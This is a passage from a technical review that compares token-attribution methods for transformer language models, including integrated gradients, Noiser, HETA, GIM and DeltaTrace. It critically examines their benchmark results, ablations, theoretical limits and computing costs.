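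In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built small transformers with known circuits. For most of these, they started with Tracr, a program that turns a simple algorithm into transformer weights. Tracr's weights look very different from those of ordinary trained models, so the researchers trained new transformers to perform the same algorithm with chosen components. During training, they repeatedly swapped activations between inputs. Swapping the activations of a component inside the circuit had to change the output as the algorithm specified, and swapping those of a component outside it had to leave the output unchanged.

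Gupta and colleagues then tested how well several methods separated the connections in the circuit from the rest in 16 of the models. ACDC, which intervenes on the connections directly, did significantly better than attribution patching with a single gradient, but did not differ significantly from attribution patching with integrated gradients over ten points. They noticed that the gradients in these models were very small, which may explain why a single gradient performed poorly.

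This is good evidence that a single gradient can miss known parts of a computation, and that the failure is not just due to scoring by deletion. It also suggests that finite interventions are not always needed, since averaged gradients did about as well. However, Gupta and colleagues suspect that the gradients were small because training continued until the models passed every test perfectly. Ordinary language models are not trained this way, are much larger, and perform many tasks at once. The lack of a significant difference across only 16 models also doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good.

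Some circularity remains even here, because the training procedure defines the circuit through activation swaps. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead, components outside the intended circuit also affected the output. They note that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, although researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable. ACDC may have benefited from its similarity to the training procedure, but that similarity cannot explain the success of integrated gradients.

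### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

Attribution scores also have mathematical limits on what they can reveal. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the total change in output from the reference. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of the inputs, it scores each input using only that input's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, have both properties.

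Suppose that an analyst wants to know how the output responds when one input changes slightly. The theorem has two main conditions. The reference must include values outside the range that the analyst cares about, and the possible models must include ones that combine any behavior inside this range with simple piecewise linear behavior outside it. Under these conditions, any test based only on complete and linear scores satisfies

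specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the lowest probability that the test detects the behavior of interest, across all models that have it. Specificity is the lowest probability that the test avoids a false alarm, across all models with a contrasting behavior. Random guessing achieves the same limit.

Suppose two models each take one input, with a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first model outputs *x*. The second model's output rises from 0 to 1.2 at *x* = 0.8, then falls to 1 at *x* = 1. Completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases because the total change is 1. But if both lines continue past *x* = 1, a small increase from the actual input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The score can't distinguish the two models because it depends on how they behave far from the actual input, near the reference.

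Integrated gradients have a similar problem with the capped sum from earlier. They divide the output equally between the two inputs, although removing either one alone has no effect. The theorem shows that integrated gradients cannot, in general, be used to infer the effects of local changes. It does not show that they divide the output difference incorrectly. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the ordinary gradient is enough to infer the effects of local changes if those changes are small enough.

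The theorem applies only to complete and linear methods, and it rules out a guarantee across a large class of models. It does not imply that such a method performs no better than chance on a particular trained transformer. Sarpong and Commey summarize the result more broadly than the theorem supports, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested how often this happens in practice, using neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each attribution method to judge whether increasing or decreasing an input would raise the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method was reliable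 on the images. The experiments did not include language models.

Their recommendation is to define the question precisely and answer it by running the model on relevant inputs. Suppose that an analyst wants to know whether changing one input by up to δ ever changes the output by at least ε, and that the output can change by at most *L* per unit of input. With *n* random values in the range, the probability of detecting such a change is at least

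1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

If *L* is 1, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, five runs detect the change 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect the change more than 90% of the time.

To find out whether replacing "Mary" with any of 50 other names would change a language model's answer, an analyst can run all 50 prompts. Testing every possible change to an embedding with 768 coordinates this way would be impractical, but many practical questions involve far fewer alternatives.

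## Experiments on input tokens

The original claim is about input tokens, and four papers from 2025 and 2026 test new attribution methods on them. Each reports that its method scores better than most or all of the alternatives it tests. These results support the claim only if the improvement comes from influential tokens whose gradients are near zero. A method can also score better because it estimates large effects more accurately, or because it perturbs tokens in the same way as the evaluation does.

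### Noise that leaves the prediction unchanged

Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, score tokens by adding random noise to their embeddings. For each prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Draw a noise vector whose coordinates each follow a standard normal distribution.
2. For each token, find the largest scale *k* at which adding *k* times this vector to the token's embedding leaves the model's top prediction unchanged. A binary search with ten steps locates *k* to within about 0.001.
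3. Take the smallest of these scales, *k*min, which belongs to the most sensitive token.
4. Add noise at this scale to one token at a time. The token's score is the resulting fall in the probability of the original prediction. Ten noise vectors make the result more stable.

For example, if three tokens tolerate noise scales of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6, each receives noise at 0.05. Using the same scale makes the falls comparable and keeps the altered embeddings fairly close to real ones. The binary search assumes that once noise has changed the prediction, more noise will not change it back, but this isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear model.

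The tests ran six models from the Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on three tasks. Known consists of factual sentences such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of". In LongRA, an irrelevant sentence separates two related words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". In WikiBio, the model continues an encyclopedia entry. The faithfulness score is the sum of Soft-NC and Soft-NS. Each is the logarithm of the ratio between the method's result and the result for random attributions, so zero means no better than random. The table gives averages over the six models.

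| Method | Known | LongRA | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.52 | 2.58 | 1.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.54 |

Noiser ranked first for every model and task, but on Known nearly all of its lead over occlusion comes from Soft-NC, where Noiser averages 1.50 and occlusion 0.19. On Soft-NS, Noiser averages 0.31 and occlusion 0.27. Huang and Chan showed that both metrics depend on the average size of the attributions, and Ghasemi Madani and colleagues did not correct for this. Some of the lead may therefore come from larger attributions rather than a better ranking of the tokens. The LongRA results also probably contain an error, because eight of the nine competing methods have the same score, to four decimal places, for both Gemma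 models.

A second test avoids perturbing the model. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues gave a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, only the half of each Known prompt's words that a method ranked highest, and asked it to complete the sentence. It gave the right answer for 51% of the prompts with the words from occlusion, 45% with those from Noiser, 31% with those from gradient times input and 20% with those from integrated gradients. Occlusion therefore scored highest, although Ghasemi Madani and colleagues conclude that Noiser surpasses existing methods on this measure. Both perturbation methods did better than the gradient methods, which is some evidence for using finite changes. However, the larger model may need different words from the ones the tested model used.

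### Why the best noise was small

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also used Known to compare ways of setting the noise scale. The table gives faithfulness averaged over all six models and for Gemma-2-9B alone.

| Noise scale | Six models | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| *k*min, the smallest tolerated scale | 1.81 | 2.18 |
| Scaled to a length of about 1 | 1.72 | 2.79 |
| Random scale | 1.21 | 1.60 |
| Each token's own largest tolerated scale | 1.17 | 1.84 |
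| *k* = 1 | 1.09 | 1.47 |
| *k*max, the largest scale that any token tolerates | 1.09 | 1.48 |

The paper says *k*min consistently gives the highest faithfulness. This is true on average, but noise with a length of about 1, which needs no binary search, did better on both Gemma models. For an embedding with 1,000 coordinates, that length corresponds to a scale of about 0.03, so the comparison favors noise far weaker than *k* = 1.

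These results show that the amount of noise matters, but they do not link the gain to saturation. A token in a flat region tolerates a lot of noise. Because the most sensitive token determines *k*min, noise at this scale may never move a less sensitive token out of its flat region, and that token would then score near zero, as it does with the gradient. Giving each token its own largest tolerated scale would perturb less sensitive tokens more, but this version did much worse, possibly because it brings every token close to the point where the prediction changes. The drops in probability would then be similar and no longer rank the tokens well.

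Small random noise also doesn't measure the same thing as the slope. A noise vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so the first-order effects cancel in the average over many vectors. For a small scale *k*, the expected fall in the probability is approximately

−½*k*² · (sum of the second derivatives along the embedding's coordinates)

With only ten vectors, the gradient term does not cancel completely. The remaining error has a standard deviation of *k* times the length of the gradient, divided by √10. At a small scale, Noiser therefore measures a mixture of curvature and leftover gradient, both of which vanish in an exactly flat region. To show that it finds influence that the gradient misses, researchers would have to check whether it correctly ranks tokens with near-zero gradients.

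### Combining attention, curvature and masking

HETA, the method by Pramanik and colleagues, includes a much larger finite change, masking each token in turn. It averages the effect of masking with a curvature score and multiplies the result by the token's attention flow. It calculates this flow by following attention weights through the layers to the position where the model makes its prediction, and weighting each token by the size of its value vectors. The flows sum to one across tokens.

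Because HETA multiplies by attention flow, a token can score low even when masking it changes the prediction a lot. Suppose that masking token A changes the prediction by 0.6, but A has an attention flow of 0.02 and a curvature score of 0. If masking and curvature are weighted equally, A's score is 0.02 × (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.006. Token B has a masking effect and a curvature score of 0.1 each, but an attention flow of 0.3, so its score is 0.3 × (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.03. HETA ranks B well above A, although masking A changes the prediction six times as much.

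The equal weighting of curvature and masking is also somewhat arbitrary. Doubling every embedding and adjusting the next layer to compensate would leave the model's outputs and the effect of masking unchanged, but it would reduce the second derivatives to a quarter of their previous values, which could change the ranking.

The main experiments compared HETA with nine other methods on GPT-J 6B, Phi-3 Medium 14B and Llama-3.1-70B. They used LongRA, WikiBio and TellMeWhy, which contains questions about why characters in short stories act as they do. The table gives Soft-NC and Soft-NS on LongRA for HETA and four of the other methods. Peering matches the hidden states of answer tokens to those of similar context tokens, and ContextCite fits a linear model to the results of many partly masked prompts.

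| Method | GPT-J 6B | Phi-3 14B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 10.3 / 2.31 | 10.8 / 2.35 | 9.9 / 2.60 |
| Peering | 2.05 / 0.50 | 2.15 / 0.49 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.87 / 0.45 | 1.95 / 0.44 | 0.13 / 0.13 |
| ReAgent | 1.68 / 0.37 | 1.66 / 0.38 | 1.55 / 0.36 |
| ContextCite | 1.42 / 0.03 | 1.50 / 0.04 | 1.17 / 0.58 |

HETA ranked first in every comparison, but there is reason to doubt the size of its lead. According to the text, ReAgent consistently ranks second, but it does so in only 5 of the 18 results columns for these three models. Peering, for example, is second on LongRA for both GPT-J and Phi-3. For Llama-3.1-70B, four of the methods have exactly the same Soft-NC on all three datasets, which is unlikely for such different tasks.

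The scale of the numbers is also puzzling. Soft-NC and Soft-NS cannot be negative in their original form, but some of the reported scores are, so the scores are presumably logarithms of ratios to random attributions, as in the Noiser experiments. If the logarithms are natural, HETA's score of 10.3 would mean that its Soft-NC was about 30,000 times that of random attributions. This is implausible because zeroing embeddings at random should also change the output noticeably.

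HETA's lead is much smaller in deletion tests. On GPT-J and LongRA, the area over the deletion curve (higher is better) was 0.60 for HETA, 0.59 for GiLOT (a method based on optimal transport), 0.57 for ReAgent and 0.52 for integrated gradients. HETA's Soft-NC on the same model and dataset was more than five times that of integrated gradients, so that large gap seems to depend heavily on the choice of evaluation.

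Pramanik and colleagues also measured how much attribution falls on the relevant half of a two-part text. Their measure, DSA, is the attribution on the marked evidence minus the attribution on the irrelevant part, after the total is scaled to one. HETA's scores are never negative, so its DSA cannot exceed 1. The reported values are between 4.25 and 5.10, so the calculation must have differed from the published definition.

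### What each part of HETA contributes

An ablation on GPT-J tests the parts separately. The results are averages over several datasets, and higher is better throughout.

| Version | Soft-NC | Soft-NS | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 9.78 | 2.31 | 4.70 |
| Just the attention flow | 3.12 | 1.52 | 2.21 |
| Just the Hessian | 2.89 | 1.45 | 2.97 |
| Just masking | 2.23 | 1.21 | 2.74 |
| Hessian and masking, without attention flow | 4.31 | 1.84 | 1.68 |
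| Hessian and masking, with equal flow for every token | 3.89 | 1.76 | 1.54 |

The Hessian alone did slightly better than masking alone on all three measures. Masking did better on another measure, the overlap between the top-ranked tokens and the marked evidence, with an F1 score of 0.82 compared with 0.68 for the Hessian (a score of 1 means the two sets of tokens match exactly). Neither term is clearly better by itself.

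Giving every token the same flow multiplies all the scores by the same number, so the last two rows of the table should be identical if the evaluation depends only on the tokens' relative scores. Their Soft-NC values differ by 0.42, which is more than the stated variation between runs of under 0.2. This is another sign that the measure depends on the size of the scores.

In a further test on four models, Pramanik and colleagues removed one part of HETA at a time and measured F1 against the marked evidence. The full method scored 0.81, compared with 0.63 for ReAgent and 0.49 for integrated gradients. HETA's score fell to 0.72 without the Hessian, 0.69 without masking and 0.64 without attention flow. Curvature, which the Hessian measures, helped less than the other two parts, and HETA did better than the other methods even when it was removed.

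None of these experiments directly tests the claim about flat regions. The closest one replaces the Hessian with squared gradients, which are zero wherever the gradient is zero. This lowered F1 from 0.89 to 0.81 and the area over the deletion curve from 0.61 to 0.52. The Hessian therefore adds information that squared gradients lack, but the results do not show whether the improvement comes from tokens with near-zero gradients.

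An activation patching test is also inconclusive. Pramanik and colleagues patched the residual-stream contributions of top-ranked tokens in 2,000 examples and measured how far the correct answer's log-probability fell. On GPT-J, the rank correlation between scores and measured effects was 0.78 for HETA and 0.41 for token gradients. Among each method's ten highest-ranked tokens, 12% of HETA's and 35% of the gradient's had an effect below 0.01. The paper attributes the gradient's poor result partly to flat regions, but a flat region gives a low score to a token with a large effect, whereas these tokens have high scores and little effect.

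HETA already masks every token, so directly testing whether masking reveals influence that gradients miss would need little extra computation. Researchers could add one gradient calculation, select the tokens with the smallest gradients, and count how many of them change the prediction when masked.

### Which faults in the gradient matter most

Edin and colleagues provide better evidence about causes, because their method, GIM, corrects three separate faults in the gradient. For each input token, GIM multiplies the corrected gradient by the difference between the token's embedding and the embedding of a space. They tested it on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The tests used six datasets, which cover yes-or-no questions, checking claims against documents, sentiment and hate speech.

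The evaluation of GIM replaces tokens one after another with the space character's embedding and averages the drop in the output as a share of its original value. Comprehensiveness starts with the highest-ranked tokens, so a larger drop is better, while sufficiency here starts with the lowest-ranked, so a smaller drop is better. GIM had higher comprehensiveness than gradient times input in 41 of 42 combinations of model and dataset. For example, with Llama-3.2 1B on yes-or-no questions, GIM scored 0.69 and gradient times input scored 0.18.

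AttnLRP came much closer, with 0.66 in the same example. Like GIM, it changes the backward pass and includes the same correction for products. AttnLRP has no version for Gemma. On the other five models, GIM had higher comprehensiveness in 17 of 30 combinations, AttnLRP in 9, and they tied in 4. This suggests that the softmax correction, which only GIM has, is not the main reason for the improvement over plain gradients.

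The ablation supports this. Edin and colleagues removed each correction in turn on five of the models. The table below shows their results averaged over all 30 combinations of these models and the six datasets.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softmax correction | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without the normalization correction | 0.55 | 0.56 |
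| Without the product correction | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | 0.38 | 0.60 |

Removing the product correction brought the results down to about the level of gradient times input. Removing the softmax correction made almost no difference on average, though the effect varied. On the hate speech dataset, removing it worsened sufficiency from 0.51 to 0.91 for Qwen2.5 3B but improved both scores for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

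Edin and colleagues designed the softmax correction for attention self-repair, but it also counteracts saturation by a single dominant position. At a temperature of 2, an attention weight of 0.999 becomes 0.969, and its slope rises from 0.001 to 0.030. If self-repair or saturation were the main weakness of token gradients, removing the correction should have worsened the results more. The evaluation replaces many tokens together, which can reveal redundancy, so it should even have favored the correction. A likely reason for the correction's small effect is that a token can also influence the output through its value vectors, whose gradients stay large when attention is saturated.

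The product correction addresses overestimation from double counting. On a path through three products that each count an input twice, this can inflate the score by a factor of eight. Tokens with inflated scores push others down the ranking, even if the others' own gradients are accurate. An influential token can therefore look unimportant even when no flat region is involved.

Normalization makes the gradient zero along the residual stream's own direction, and the correction restores that part of the gradient by holding the scale factor constant. Unlike with an inactive unit or a saturated softmax, scaling the residual stream further would not reach a point where the block's input suddenly changes, so a small perturbation along that direction would not reveal any influence either.

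The experiment is limited because the evaluation and the attribution both use the space character as the replacement, and because Edin and colleagues chose the temperature using Gemma-2 2B on two of the six test datasets. They left out perturbation methods because of the computation required, so the results show that correcting the gradient helps, but not whether perturbing tokens would help more. The ablation also cannot rule out saturation in MLP neurons, since none of the three corrections deals with a neuron that is switched off.

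### Slopes between two runs

*DeltaTrace*, from October 2026, deals with saturation in every part of the network. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a reference in which an end-of-sequence token replaces each context token being explained. The response is the same in both runs, and its total log-probability is the target score. The method then works backwards from the difference in this score, using average slopes between the two runs, as DeepLIFT does, instead of the slopes at the original input.

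For the earlier softplus step from −5 to 0, the average slope is 0.137, about 20 times the slope at −5. Multiplying the average slope by the distance of 5 gives the full change in softplus, 0.686.

Attention needs another rule, because the weights and values change together. Let *P* be an attention weight and *V* the value it multiplies, with bars for the average over the two runs and Δ for the difference between them. Then

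Δ(*PV*) = *P̄* · Δ*V* + Δ*P* · *V̄*

Suppose a head's weight on one position is 0.999 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the reference, and the value there is 2 and 1, respectively. The value at the only other position is 0 in both runs. The head's output is then 1.998 on the original and 0.5 on the reference, a difference of 1.498. The rule assigns 0.7495 × 1 = 0.7495 to the change in value and 0.499 × 1.5 = 0.7485 to the change in weight. The ordinary gradient at the original prompt estimates 0.999 for the value and only 0.014 for the weight. It captures the token's influence through its value but misses nearly all of its influence on where the head attends.

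Each input token's score is the dot product of its propagated slopes and the difference between its two embeddings. The scores of all masked tokens sum to the measured change in the response's log-probability, and a negative score means that the token makes the response less likely.

The experiments on Qwen3-8B used 1,243 examples from 13 tasks, including finding facts in long texts, tracking variable assignments, combining several facts and solving mathematical problems. The next table gives deletion scores for six of the tasks. The evaluation replaces the highest-ranked tokens with end-of-sequence tokens in 20 steps, and lower scores are better. FlashTrace recursively traces the sources of a response through the model, while the perturbation baseline alters single tokens.

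| Task | Single-token perturbation | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding two keys | 0.095 | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Finding eight keys | 0.499 | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| Tracking a variable, six steps | 0.458 | 0.338 | 0.122 | 0.111 |
| Combining facts (HotpotQA) | 0.133 | 0.155 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| Combining facts (MoreHopQA) | 0.249 | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |
| Mathematics | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |

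DeltaTrace had the best deletion score of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks. FlashTrace did better on all three tasks that require the values of several keys. The comparison somewhat favors DeltaTrace, because the deletion test ends at the same fully masked prompt that DeltaTrace uses as its reference.

DeltaTrace also did well on tests that do not perturb anything and instead measure how much of the known evidence a method ranks near the top. For variable tracking, the average was 88% for DeltaTrace, 79% for AttnLRP, 77% for FlashTrace and 30% for single-token perturbation. On HotpotQA, AttnLRP found all the supporting facts in 87.5% of examples and DeltaTrace in 85.4%, but this dataset has only 48 examples.

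The poor result for single-token perturbation is evidence against the idea that finite changes are better in general. The method may do poorly because the response stays fixed. If the model has already written a variable's value in its reasoning, it may copy the value from there when the token in the prompt is missing. The prompt often repeats information too, so changing a single token leaves other copies in place, whereas masking the whole context removes all the copies in the prompt.

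DeltaTrace uses average slopes to correct for saturation, but the main comparison does not show how much they help. It includes neither gradient times input nor a version of DeltaTrace that uses tangents instead of average slopes. AttnLRP starts from a single run, but it differs from DeltaTrace in several other ways. An ablation that changed only the slopes, with the same reference and target score, would be a much better test.

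Results on Qwen3.5-9B suggest that DeltaTrace handles more than softmax saturation well. This model combines ordinary attention with recurrent-memory layers that have no attention softmax. DeltaTrace had better deletion scores than FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks, and it found all the supporting facts in 96% of HotpotQA examples, compared with 58% for FlashTrace.

DeltaTrace's success, whatever its cause, is poor evidence that small perturbations reveal influence that gradient attribution misses, because its reference replaces all the context being explained. That is about as large a change as an analyst can make without altering the question or the response.

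### Computing cost

The table estimates the computation needed to score 500 tokens, in units of one forward pass, assuming a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass.

| Method | Main calculations | Approximate forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | One forward and one backward pass | 3 |
| GIM | The same, with a modified backward pass | 3 |
| DeltaTrace | Two forward passes and a reverse pass that recomputes activations | 6 or more |
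| Occlusion | One run per token, plus the original | 501 |
| HETA | One masked run and at least one Hessian product per token | 3,500 or more |
| Noiser | Ten search runs and ten scoring runs per token | 10,000 |

The figure for Noiser assumes the search uses only one noise vector. Repeating the search for all ten would take about 55,000 runs. The estimate for HETA assumes a Hessian product takes twice as much computation as a gradient. Pramanik and colleagues reduce the Hessian computation by using an approximation and dividing long prompts into windows, but HETA still needs the masked runs.

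HETA's reported running time is hard to reconcile with these requirements. Pramanik and colleagues report 455 seconds for 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens with GPT-J on one A100 GPU. Masking every token one at a time takes 512,000 forward passes, so the GPU would have had to complete more than 1,100 a second. That is well beyond an A100's theoretical peak speed for a model with 6 billion parameters, even without computing the Hessian.

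*DeltaTrace* took 11.4 seconds for 16 examples on Qwen3-8B, or about 0.7 seconds each, compared with 12.2 seconds for FlashTrace. Its peak memory use was 18.8 gigabytes, compared with 21.5 for FlashTrace. A method can therefore use finite changes throughout the network without running the model again for every token.

### Results that recur across the studies

Plain gradients did poorly in all three studies that included them, and those studies used different evaluations, models and tasks. Noiser and GIM each outperformed gradient times input by a wide margin, and HETA's rankings matched measured patching effects much better than token-gradient rankings did. The finding that single gradients rank tokens poorly therefore seems fairly secure.

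Integrated gradients did not reliably fix the problem. In the Noiser experiments, they scored below gradient times input on all three tasks. In the experiments by Edin and colleagues, they scored slightly better on average, but their comprehensiveness for Qwen2.5 1.5B was between 0.00 and 0.03 on five of the six datasets. If gradients failed mainly because the model's output is flat near the original input, averaging them along a path should have helped more consistently. However, an unsuitable reference input could also explain the failures, and the Noiser comparison used zero embeddings, which are unfamiliar to these models.

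Altering one token at a time gave mixed results. Occlusion did better than gradient times input on LongRA and WikiBio but worse on Known. In the DeltaTrace experiments, single-token perturbation had a better deletion score than AttnLRP on 6 of 13 tasks, but found far less of the evidence in the variable-tracking task. The advantage of a finite change therefore depends on the task and on whether other tokens supply the same information.

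No study compares any two of the four new methods, so the studies do not establish which is best. Noiser and HETA were tested on two of the same datasets with two of the same evaluation scores, but on different models, and the scores depend too much on the size of the attributions to compare across papers. GIM and DeltaTrace were both compared with AttnLRP. GIM narrowly outperformed it, and DeltaTrace had a better deletion score than AttnLRP on 12 of 13 tasks. These results do not show which of the two is better, because GIM was tested on classification and DeltaTrace on long responses.
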